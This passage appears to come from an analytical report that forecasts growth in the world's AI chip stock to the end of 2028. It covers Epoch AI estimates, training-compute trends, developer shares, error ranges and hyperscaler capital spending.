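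An error that mainly affects later quarters changes the slope. For example, Jensen Huang's figures implied 18% more Blackwell GPUs than Epoch AI's model did. Nvidia sold nearly all of these chips in 2025, so correcting the shortfall would raise the end of the line but not the beginning. If every quarter's Blackwell count were 18% higher, growth since 2024 would be 2.95 times a year instead of 2.7, and the doubling time would fall from 8.3 months to 7.7. The range from the fit does not account for this kind of error.

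Epoch AI's revisions can also change when computing capacity appears to have been added. The *Changelog* (2026) describes a January update that raised the estimated total capacity of TPUs by 36% but the estimated number of chips by only 5%. Experts had told Epoch AI that Google moved to its newer chips sooner than the model assumed. For Nvidia, the same update fixed a programming error that had made the model's prices too high. With the error fixed, estimated sales of H100s and H200s exceeded what Nvidia had apparently sold, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions.

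The estimate also depends on when the fit ends in the product cycle, because new chip generations arrive only every year or two. In 2025, companies spent about 1.6 times as much on AI chips as in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that each dollar bought 91% more performance, mostly because of Blackwell. (This performance measure differs slightly from H100e, so it does not exactly match the growth in additions.) The period since 2024 includes one full transition, from Hopper to Blackwell, and the first months of another. A fit that ends just before a new generation arrives tends to give a lower growth rate than one that ends just after.

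A longer history would cover more product cycles, but it would also include 2023 and the much smaller market before it. Waiting is the only way to get more data from the current period, and each year adds just four quarters.

### Exponential growth and S-shaped curves

Even a perfectly measured growth rate would not show how long the growth will last. Sales of a new product often follow an S-shaped curve, growing quickly at first and then levelling off as they approach a limit. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

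A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here K is the ceiling on additions, r is their growth rate when they are far below K, and t₀ is the time when they reach K/2. The growth rate at any time is r(1 − A/K). When A is much smaller than K, this is close to r, so the curve is nearly exponential.

If additions would grow 2.5-fold a year without a ceiling, they would grow 2.4-fold a year at 5% of the ceiling and 2.3-fold at 10%. Seven quarters of uncertain estimates could not reliably distinguish these rates from 2.5-fold. Growth would slow to 2-fold a year at a quarter of the ceiling and 1.6-fold at half.

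Additions would take only about 2.4 years to grow from 10% to 50% of the ceiling, roughly the time from mid-2026 to the end of 2028. The slowdown could therefore be almost invisible at the start of the forecast period and severe by the end. Forecasters cannot rule this out from past sales, because very different ceilings fit the sales data almost equally well. To estimate the ceiling, they have to look at how much companies can spend and how many chips companies can make and power.

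## How training compute depends on the chip stock

The compute used to train the largest AI models has grown by a factor of four to five per year, while the world's chip stock has recently grown by a factor of about 2.6 per year. Both rates can hold for a while because even the largest training run uses a small share of the world's chips.

Training compute is the total number of operations in a run:

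training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × training time

where utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, often about 40%. Take Colossus, the xAI machine that was the world's largest in March 2025. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, its 200,000 chips had a peak speed of 2 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilization it would need about 72 days to perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is Epoch AI's estimate for training xAI's model Grok 4. Yet Colossus held less than 3% of the world's operating AI chips at the time, if installation takes about three months.

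### Growth since 1952

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collects training compute estimates for 123 notable systems, the oldest from 1952. Until 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, roughly as fast as ordinary computer chips improved. Then researchers took up deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, and the doubling time fell to about six months. From late 2015, starting with the Go-playing program AlphaGo, a few companies also trained models that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of the time.

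Sevilla and colleagues put these very large models on a separate trend that doubled only every ten months. They had just 16 such models, chosen partly by judgement, and warned that the slower growth might be noise. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the trend again with three times as much data and defined a frontier model more simply, as one that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Training compute for these models had grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. That figure leaves out two later versions of AlphaGo, which used most of their compute to play games against themselves. Including them lowers the rate to a factor of 3.3.

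| Period | Models | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | All notable models | 1.5× | 21 months |
| 2010 to 2022 | Notable models, without the very large ones | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
| Late 2015 to 2022 | Very large models | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
| 2018 to May 2024 | Ten largest at release | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Since 2020 | Frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months |

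The last row is Epoch AI's latest figure, from November 2026, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold growth a year. The fivefold rate is mostly an assumption for the period since early 2025, which has few data points because the companies with the largest models rarely disclose how they trained them. In July 2026, the largest run for which Epoch AI had an estimate was still Grok 4, then a year old. At fivefold growth a year, someone should by then have trained a model with about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, and perhaps someone had.

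### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI has split the growth in frontier training compute since 2018 into three factors:

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

Multiplying the three growth rates gives 3.6 times a year, less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly. They differ because Epoch AI knows the number of chips for some models and the training time for others, so each rate describes a slightly different set of models. For the models with all three numbers, the product grew 4.3 times a year, close to the direct measurement. Utilization seems to have risen about 10% a year, but only 22 models had an estimate.

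A third of the growth therefore came from running chips for longer, which takes no new chips at all. There is a limit to this. A developer who starts a run early has to use the chips and methods of that time, while a rival who starts later can use better ones. Suppose that progress in chips and methods makes training more productive at a continuous rate g per year, and that a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A run lasting D years has to start D years before that date, so the value of its compute is proportional to

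D · e^(−gD)

The best length for a training run, D, is 1/g, where g is the continuous annual growth rate of what a dollar of training compute can achieve. Epoch AI estimates that each year better methods triple what a given amount of compute can achieve, and hardware performance per dollar multiplies by 1.35. That gives g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. At that rate, the longest runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% range of August 2025 to September 2029. For training compute to keep growing 4.2 times a year after that, the hardware used in each run would have to grow 4.2 times a year, up from 3 times.

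### The largest machines

The hardware for a large training run is usually in one place, so the size of the largest machines matters more to a developer than the world's total chip stock. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers just over 500 machines from 2019 to early 2025. Its growth rates come from the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. Their performance doubled every nine months because the number of chips per machine and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year and power demand by 2.0, so each doubled in twelve to thirteen months.

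This nine-month doubling is for the largest machines, whereas the one in the New York Times forecast is for all the world's AI chips. The largest machines could keep doubling even if total chip sales stopped growing, as long as companies put more of their chips in one place. The supercomputer data also cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity, so they are a poor guide to the total.

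The largest machines owned by companies grew 3.0 times a year in performance when each is rated at its fastest number format. Multiplying this by 1.4 to account for longer training runs gives 4.2 times a year, which fits the growth in training compute. These machines also had about ten times the performance that the largest known training runs needed.

The capacity record for a single data center has grown even faster. The seven-month doubling that Epoch AI found is equal to 3.3 times a year:

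| Date | Largest data center | Capacity in H100e |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.5 million |
| October 2027 (expected) | Google's Goodnight site | 2.0 million |
| November 2027 (expected) | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million |
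| January 2028 (expected) | Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million |

The fit uses ten observations. When Epoch AI varied the capacities and dates within their likely errors, most of the growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, after which Cedar Rapids and Hyperion should bring the record back toward the trend. Extending the trend line to January 2028 gives a little over 5 million H100e. Hyperion would still be about 30% below that, or three to four months late, and construction delays would widen the gap.

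The largest data center's share of the world's operating chip stock has also been growing. If installation takes three months, Colossus 1 held about 3% of that stock in September 2024, and Colossus 2 held between 4% and 5% in November 2026. However, the owner of a large data center may divide it among several jobs or connect it to other sites for one training run, although Epoch AI says connecting sites is still uncommon.

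### OpenAI's share of the stock

A developer's compute can also grow faster than the world's chip stock if the developer rents or buys a larger share of the chips. OpenAI is the best-documented case because it has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centers it uses. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) reports 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025. Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, describes this as compute tripling every year.

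Computing capacity grew faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt. To convert power into computing capacity, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that OpenAI added Nvidia chips in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them, after a delay for installation. Including servers and other equipment, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts. A GB200, a Blackwell chip, needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.5 H100s. A gigawatt can therefore power about 690,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal about 1.2 million H100s.

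By this method, OpenAI had 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The stock grew 17-fold in two years, or about fourfold a year. The main doubt is whether OpenAI's gigawatts cover only computing equipment, which Epoch AI thinks is about 90% likely, or also include cooling and power losses. In the second case, OpenAI had only a little over 1 million H100e at the end of 2025.

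It's less clear that OpenAI's share of the world's chips has been rising. In 2024 the world's stock of sold chips grew more than fourfold, at least as fast as OpenAI's capacity, although part of the recorded growth came from better coverage in Epoch AI's data. In 2025 OpenAI's capacity grew faster than the world's stock. If chips take three months to install, OpenAI's share of the operating stock rose from about 8% to 11% during the year.

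An estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending is close to the power-based figure for the end of 2025, at 1.64 million H100e, but differs for the end of 2024, at 506,000. By this estimate, OpenAI's share stayed at about 10%. Epoch AI trusts the power figures more because converting a year's spending into capacity on a given date takes more assumptions.

Anthropic's share of the operating stock probably rose, from about 4% at the end of 2024 to 7% a year later. Epoch AI estimates that its capacity grew from 209,000 H100e to 1.19 million over that year, though the later figure relies partly on an investor memo by OpenAI, a competitor, that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Google DeepMind had perhaps 1.6 million H100e, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These four developers and OpenAI together used less than 40% of the operating stock, so there were still many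 chips they could take over.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Some of this money paid for chips that another frontier developer already had. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, from xAI, which increased its capacity by a quarter of its level at the end of 2025 without adding to the world's chip stock. By May 2026, renting a GPU for an hour cost about 30% more than at the start of the year, according to Epoch AI, so spending may have grown faster than capacity.

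Announcements of future capacity are weaker evidence. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that OpenAI reached its target for US capacity years early. But the total includes newly contracted capacity, 3 gigawatts of it from the previous 90 days, so it isn't comparable to the 1.9 gigawatts in use at the end of 2025.

### How long the share can keep rising

If a group of developers grows by a factor a each year and the world's operating stock by a factor b, their share after t years is

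share(t) = share(0) × (a/b)^t

Josh You of Epoch AI gave the earlier example of two developers whose share rises from 20% to about 80% within five years. With a = 4 and b = 3, their share grows by a third each year and doubles in ln 2 / ln(4/3) = 2.4 years.

If the world's stock doubled only every nine months, or 2.5 times a year, the developers would run out of chips to take over much sooner:

| Years from the start | World stock grows 3× a year | World stock grows 2.5× a year |
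|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | more than 100% |
| 5 | 84% | more than 100% |

OpenAI and Anthropic had about 18% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025. In the second case, where the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, three years of fourfold annual growth would raise their share to roughly three-quarters by the end of 2028. That seems unlikely, because Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing capacity and use much of it for their own products, although Google also rents chips to Anthropic. Other companies also train and run their own models. If OpenAI and Anthropic could never get more than half the stock, their fourfold growth would have to end in early 2028 if the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, or in mid-2029 if it grew threefold.

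### When the share stops rising

Once the leading developers' share of the chip stock stops rising, they can add computing capacity only as fast as the world does. If training runs have also reached their longest useful length, training compute can double only as fast as the stock, every nine months instead of every five or six. A single developer could exceed that pace for a while by using more of its chips for one run. OpenAI has some room to do this. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users, and that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. But taking chips from paying users reduces revenue, and running fewer experiments makes it harder to find better methods.

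Alternatively, the world's chip stock could grow faster. For developers to keep quadrupling their capacity each year at a constant share, the whole industry's annual additions would also have to grow about fourfold each year. Chips have typically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending would have to triple annually. In You's view, this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

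You also argues that slower growth would not halt AI progress in 2029. Buyers with a flat budget still add chips every year, and each year's chips are better than the last. Suppose buyers add 60 units in one year, raising the stock from 40 to 100, and spending then stops growing. If each dollar buys 30% more capacity every year, they add 78 units the next year, then 101, then 132. The stock still grows by a factor of 1.8 in the first year of flat spending, 1.6 in the second and 1.5 in the third.

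Models could also improve quickly without any growth in training compute if better methods keep tripling what developers can achieve with a given amount of compute each year, as Epoch AI estimates they have. The 90% range for that estimate is wide, from two to six times a year. The estimate also comes from a period when compute for experiments was growing fast, so progress in methods might slow if the chip supply grows more slowly.

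## Projecting the stock to the end of 2028

The forecast of 200 million H100e by the end of 2028 depends heavily on when the stock reached 20 million. If the stock doubles every nine months, dating the 20 million figure nine months earlier doubles the forecast. The New York Times gave that figure for August 2026, but Epoch AI's estimate of sales puts the stock at that level as early as the end of 2025.

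### The starting point

With n months left until the end of 2028, a nine-month doubling gives

stock at the end of 2028 = starting stock × 2^(n/9)

| Starting figure | Stock at the end of 2028 | Date it passes 200 million | Slowest doubling that still reaches 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million in early August 2026 | 185 million | early 2029 | 8.7 months |
| 20.2 million on March 31, 2026 | 257 million | September 2028 | 10.0 months |
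| 20 million at the end of 2025 | 320 million | June 2028 | 10.8 months |
| 32 million at the end of June 2026 | 323 million | June 2028 | 11.3 months |

The last row agrees well with the one above it because the sold stock did in fact double about every nine months in between.

The forecast falls short of 200 million only with the August figure, which is too low to be a count of chips sold. It could be a count of chips in operation if installation took about seven months, which seems slow. Epoch AI notes that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and a few weeks by the end of that year. But the full delay between sale and use can be longer, because Nvidia may record a sale before the cloud company receives the chips, for example when a server maker buys them.

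If we count chips sold, the stock can double every 11 months and still reach 200 million by the end of 2028. At that rate it multiplies by a little over 2.1 each year, compared with 2.5 for a nine-month doubling.

### How additions turn into stock

A single doubling time does not show how a slowdown in sales would affect the stock. A simple model does, by adding each year's sales and subtracting the chips that go out of use:

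S(t+1) = S(t) + A(t+1) − R(t+1)

Here S is the stock at the end of a year, A is the capacity that buyers add during the year, and R is the capacity they retire. Leaving out retirements for the moment and dividing by S(t) gives the stock's yearly growth factor:

S(t+1) / S(t) = 1 + A(t+1) / S(t)

In 2025 buyers added about 13.3 million H100e to a stock of about 6.7 million, tripling it to about 20 million. To triple it again in 2026, they would have to add about 40 million H100e, three times as much as in 2025.

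If additions grow by a constant factor a every year, the stock after n years is

S(n) = S(0) + A(0) × (a + a² + … + aⁿ)

When a is well above 1, the latest years' additions make up most of this sum, and the original stock soon hardly matters. The stock becomes nearly proportional to the latest year's additions, so the two grow at nearly the same rate. The ratio of the stock to the year's additions approaches a/(a − 1), and its distance from that limit shrinks by a factor of a each year.

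If additions grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, the ratio of the stock to annual additions approaches 1.67. The ratio was close to that limit at the end of 2025, at 1.5, which is why the stock and additions have recently grown at similar rates. If the growth factor for additions fell to 1.5 a year, the limit would rise to 3, and the stock would grow faster than additions for several years as the ratio approached that limit.

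Starting from 20 million at the end of 2025, with 13.3 million added that year, four rates of growth in additions give the following stocks in millions of H100e:

| Yearly growth in additions | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | Growth of the stock in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 53 | 137 | 345 | 2.5× |
| 2× | 47 | 100 | 207 | 2.1× |
| 1.5× | 40 | 70 | 115 | 1.6× |
| No growth | 33 | 47 | 60 | 1.3× |

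Additions that double every twelve months are therefore enough to reach 200 million, even though the stock would take 11.5 months to double in 2028 rather than nine. Even with no growth in additions, the stock would triple over the three years.

### With the data from 2026

Purchases made by mid-2026 already determine part of the answer, so a forecast made now should start from them. Epoch AI's January release covers only part of the fourth quarter of 2025. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts sales for that quarter at about 4.5 million H100e, including 2.96 million from Nvidia and 976,000 from Google. Using these figures, and lowering Amazon's earlier sales to match the company's own chip count, gives a sold stock of 20.5 million H100e at the end of 2025.

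The stock was nearly 32 million by the end of June 2026, so buyers must have added about 11.4 million in six months. If growth was steady over the two quarters, they added about 6.1 million in the second. Nobody has published that figure, and a small revision to the mid-2026 stock would change it by several hundred thousand.

Applying the same model quarter by quarter from this point gives these stocks, again in millions of H100e:

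| Yearly growth in additions | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2028 if chips last three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 49 | 120 | 297 | 276 |
| 2.2× | 48 | 109 | 243 | 222 |
| 2× | 48 | 102 | 211 | 190 |
| 1.5× | 46 | 85 | 143 | 123 |
| No growth | 44 | 69 | 93 | 73 |

The results are closer together than before. The top row falls from 345 million to 297 million because additions grew more slowly than 2.5 times a year in the first half of 2026. The bottom row rises because buyers were adding 6.1 million H100e a quarter by then, up from an average of 3.3 million in 2025. The 2.2× row assumes that yearly additions keep growing at the rate they did between mid-2025 and mid-2026, and it ends well above 200 million.

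For the stock to reach exactly 200 million, quarterly additions have to grow by a factor of about 1.9 a year, doubling in just under 13 months. The stock has to double about every 11 months. Additions can grow more slowly than the stock because the stock is still small compared with yearly sales.

One strong quarter could change these figures noticeably. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. If all other additions grew by 21%, as Nvidia's data center revenue did in its latest fiscal quarter, total additions that quarter were about 8.2 million H100e. From that level, additions would only have to double every 15 months to bring the stock to 200 million, and doubling every year would bring it to 234 million. This calculation is rough because Nvidia's revenue is only a proxy for the capacity it sold.

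AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI published in April 2025, independently projects similar growth. It has the stock growing 2.25 times a year, from 10 million H100e to 100 million by the end of 2027. This rate is the product of annual growth of 1.35 times in chip efficiency and 1.65 times in chip production. Applying the same two rates to Epoch AI's figures for additions, starting from the end of 2024, gives 101 million H100e at the end of 2027 and about 228 million at the end of 2028.

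### Chips that wear out or become obsolete

The right-hand column of the table assumes that every chip lasts exactly three years, so all chips sold through 2025 would be gone by the end of 2028. Losing them would reduce the stock by 7% if additions grow 2.5-fold a year, but by 22% if additions do not grow. To still reach 200 million, additions would have to grow slightly more than 2-fold a year instead of 1.9-fold.

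If chips were retired after four years, the stock at the end of 2028 would lose less than 7 million H100e, because buyers had acquired so little before 2025. When the stock grows fast, newer models quickly make up more of its capacity. Epoch AI found that when the total computing power of Nvidia chips grows 2.3 times a year, older generations tend to fall below half of that total about four years after their introduction.

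The chips that owners have most reason to scrap make up very little of the total. An A100 draws 400 watts and supplies about a third of an H100e, which works out to roughly 1,270 watts per H100e. A B200 needs only about 475, so an owner short of electricity could get 2.7 times as much capacity from the same power by replacing A100s with B200s. But the A100s in Epoch AI's data, including the version for China, add up to only about 0.3 million H100e. The H100s and H200s sold through October 2025 add up to 4.3 million H100e, or 2% of the forecast 200 million. For retirements to remove 20 million H100e by the end of 2028, owners would also have to scrap the Blackwell chips they bought in 2025.

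### Counting only chips in operation

The delay between sale and use matters more than retirement. Depending on its length, it excludes the chips sold in the last one or two quarters of 2028, and with growth this fast those account for a large part of the sold stock. The growth needed to reach 200 million is therefore quite different for each count:

| Chips that count toward the 200 million | Yearly growth in additions needed | Doubling time of additions |
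|---|---|---|
| All chips sold | 1.9× | 12.7 months |
| Chips in operation, three-month delay | 2.2× | 10.5 months |
| Chips in operation, six-month delay | 2.6× | 8.6 months |

If the forecast is about chips in operation and the delay is six months, additions doubling every nine months would give about 190 million, slightly less than forecast. If it is about chips sold, the same growth would exceed the forecast by almost 100 million.

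### Error bars

The scenarios show the result of each growth rate, but not how far growth might stray from its past average. If the stock grew 2.5 to 3.0 times a year from mid-2026, the 90% range from the seven-quarter fit, it would reach between about 300 and 400 million at the end of 2028. This range is much too narrow because it rests on the assumption that sales return to the trend line after an unusual quarter.

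J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), instead treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each period's change is the average change plus a random shock, and the next period starts where the last one ended, so a shock has a permanent effect. This also seems more realistic for chip sales. A company that cancels an order for a large data center does not usually double its chip purchases the next quarter to return to the trend.

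For quarterly additions A(t), the model is

ln A(t+1) = ln A(t) + μ + n(t)

where μ is the average change and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. A forecaster estimates μ as the average of the m changes on record and extends it τ quarters into the future. The variance of the forecast error is then

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, comes from new shocks, which add up over the forecast period. The second comes from the error in the estimated average. With m changes, the variance of that average is K²/m, and extending it over τ quarters multiplies the variance by τ². A longer record reduces the second term but not the first.

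Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on cost records for 53 technologies. They made forecasts from earlier dates, using only the data up to each date, and compared them with the actual costs that followed. The errors grew with the forecast horizon about as the theory predicted. Their evidence concerns costs, which generally fall steadily, so applying the formula to sales of computing capacity goes beyond what they tested.

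From the first quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, the record of additions contains nine quarterly changes. On average, additions rose 24% a quarter, or 2.4 times a year, and K was about 0.08, which means that a typical quarter's growth was about eight percentage points above or below the average. With so few changes, K is itself uncertain, so the 90% range needs 1.86 standard deviations on each side instead of the usual 1.64. The ranges for quarterly additions, in millions of H100e, are:

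| Quarter | Central forecast | 90% range | Factor in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 9 | 7–12 | 1.25 |
| Fourth quarter of 2027 | 22 | 14–35 | 1.6 |
| Fourth quarter of 2028 | 52 | 27–101 | 1.9 |

With 40 recorded changes instead of nine and the same K, the last factor would fall from 1.9 to 1.6. Even ten years of data would leave a wide range, because most of the remaining error would come from future shocks.

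The range for the stock is narrower than the range for additions in the final quarter because the 32 million H100e already sold by mid-2026 do not need to be forecast, and additions in 2026 and 2027 are easier to predict than those at the end of 2028. Adding up the ten quarters, with each shock carrying over into all later ones, gives a central forecast of about 270 million H100e for the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 178 to 420 million. The forecast of 200 million is near the bottom of this range.

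One period's shock may also affect the next. Farmer and Lafond found larger errors than a simple random walk would produce, which they explained by letting part of each shock carry over into the next period's change. A carry-over of 0.63 best matched their hindcasts. With that value, the range for the stock widens to about 155 to 485 million.

A longer record does not help here. Starting in the second quarter of 2022 gives 16 changes instead of nine, but these include the surge of 2023, when additions more than doubled in a single quarter. K then rises from 0.08 to 0.17 and average growth rises to 3.0 times a year. The central forecast becomes about 410 million H100e, with a 90% range from 178 million to more than a billion. A longer record improves the forecast only if the earlier quarters came from the same kind of market as the later ones, and the surge of 2023 suggests they did not.

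Even the range of 155 to 485 million probably has too high a lower bound. Some of the quarterly figures are averages or interpolations, so K understates how much real sales have varied. A pricing error shared by every quarter would also shift the projected stock by the same percentage.

The random walk also sets no upper limit on quarterly purchases. In the central forecast, companies buy 52 million H100e in the last quarter of 2028, more than eight times as much as in the second quarter of 2026 and well over all the compute sold by mid-2026.

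## Whether spending can grow fast enough

Quarterly additions grow when companies spend more on chips and when each dollar buys more computing capacity:

growth in additions = growth in chip spending × growth in price-performance

Price-performance is the computing capacity a dollar buys. The faster it improves, the less companies need to increase spending to keep additions to the chip stock doubling every nine months.

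### What a dollar buys

In May 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI assumed that chips become about 1.3 times as cost-effective each year. In August, Epoch AI published a higher estimate of 1.49, with a 90% range of 1.36 to 1.66. Epoch AI measures cost-effectiveness by dividing the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. The estimate depends on which chips companies bought as well as on how good the best ones were.

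Most of the improvement came after mid-2024, as buyers moved from Hopper to Blackwell. Nvidia's prices have risen, but much more slowly than performance. After adjusting for inflation, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance.

A growth rate of 1.49 a year is too high for a forecast in H100e. Epoch AI measured performance for this estimate as peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so speed in any number format raises a chip's score. The GB300 is about 50% faster than the GB200 at 4-bit arithmetic but no faster at 8-bit. It counts as about 3.8 H100s by this measure but only 2.5 in H100e. Counting every GB300 as 2.5 H100s lowers the growth rate to about 1.4 a year.

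In the same data, spending on AI chips rose from $38.5 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $60.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a factor of 1.56. Each dollar also bought about 1.5 times as many H100e, so additions grew by the product of the two factors, about 2.3.

Price-performance also rises when buyers switch to chips with lower profit margins. In late 2025, a dollar Google spent on its TPU v6e bought 2.5 times as much performance as a dollar spent on a GB300. Nvidia's price includes its large profit margin, whereas Epoch AI prices a TPU at what Google pays to have it made. If buyers had moved a tenth of that quarter's spending from GB300s to v6es, the average dollar would have bought about 15% more performance. The recent jump in Broadcom's TPU shipments suggests such a shift may be under way.

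However, buyers can make this switch only once. Google has started selling TPUs to other companies, which will presumably have to pay Google a margin too. Rising memory prices also make chips more expensive. A price cut by Nvidia would let the same budget buy more chips, but only if factories could make them.

The 1.4 could easily be off by a tenth in either direction. This table gives the yearly growth in spending that buyers would need, both for a nine-month doubling of additions and for the slower growth that would still bring the sold stock to 200 million H100e by the end of 2028:

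| Yearly growth in price-performance | Spending growth needed for additions to grow 2.5× a year | Spending growth needed to reach 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.9× | 1.5× |
| 1.4× | 1.8× | 1.4× |
| 1.5× | 1.7× | 1.3× |

If spending stayed at its second-quarter 2026 level, better chips alone would still bring the stock to about 130 million H100e by the end of 2028.

### What the doubling would cost

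Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Only part of this pays for chips. Alphabet said that about 60% of its spending would go to servers and the rest to data centers and networking, as S&P Global (2026) reported. If chips keep the same share of the total, all capital spending has to grow as fast as chip spending. Starting from $730 billion, the four companies would spend:

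| Yearly growth | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | $1.0 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| 1.7× | $1.2 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| 1.9× | $1.4 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

Spending a larger share on servers would help a little. If the share rose from 60% to 70%, chip spending could grow by an extra sixth without total spending changing. But new chips need somewhere to run, so companies cannot put off spending on buildings for long.

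The world economy could in principle afford these sums. Epoch AI puts all AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, which is almost 1% of world output and about 3% of the US economy. If it grew 1.7 to 1.9 times a year, it would reach about 3% of world output in 2028. That is a very large share for one kind of equipment, most of which wears out or becomes obsolete within a few years.

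So far, spending has grown fast enough. Capital spending by the four companies and Oracle had been rising about 70% a year since 2023, and it has grown faster in 2026. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) forecast just over $600 billion for the five companies, implying they spent about $440 billion in 2025. They now plan to spend about $820 billion in 2026, 1.9 times the 2025 figure. In the third quarter, the four largest spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

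Additions to the chip stock have nevertheless grown more slowly than 2.5 times a year because price-performance stalled before Rubin. Unless Rubin restarts the improvement, companies will have to increase their spending even faster.

None of the four has given a figure for 2027. Amazon expects to spend considerably more than in 2026, and Alphabet also expects an increase. Bank of America expects the hyperscalers to spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) cites a higher industry forecast of $1.3 trillion, or 1.8 times the 2026 plans. That would be just enough for additions to keep doubling every nine months.

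Analysts have recently underestimated spending. Their average forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to Reuters figures reported by The Next Web (2026). Forecasts for 2027 could rise in the same way, although the companies now have much less spare cash to fund further increases.

### Spending has overtaken cash flow

In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the five companies' capital spending would soon exceed their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests in anything. It based the projection on trends since 2023, with operating cash flow growing about 23% a year and capital spending about three times as fast. The projection meant that the companies' combined free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital spending, would fall to zero.

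This happened on schedule. 王 gives third-quarter results for four of the companies, and CNA's *Oracle tops estimates as AI demand tempers cash-burn fears* gives Oracle's for the three months to the end of August:

| Company | When Epoch AI projected that spending would pass cash flow | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | already passed | −$5.4 billion |
| Amazon | mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
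| Alphabet | early 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |
| All five | third quarter of 2026 | −$31.5 billion |

Alphabet and Meta ran deficits earlier than their own trends implied. A $5.2 billion European fine and a growing inventory of TPUs made Alphabet's quarter worse, though the fine alone does not account for its deficit. Microsoft's surplus was a little larger than it would otherwise have been because other companies delivered some data center capacity late. CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* reported that Microsoft spent $45.2 billion, including leases, instead of the planned $50 billion.

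Over the first nine months of the year, the five companies' capital spending doubled to $556.9 billion, while their operating cash flow rose 29% to $542.9 billion (Murugaboopathy, 2026, *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*). Their capital spending exceeded their operating cash flow for the first time in data going back to 2011. The deficit was only $14 billion, so they had still run a small surplus in the first half.

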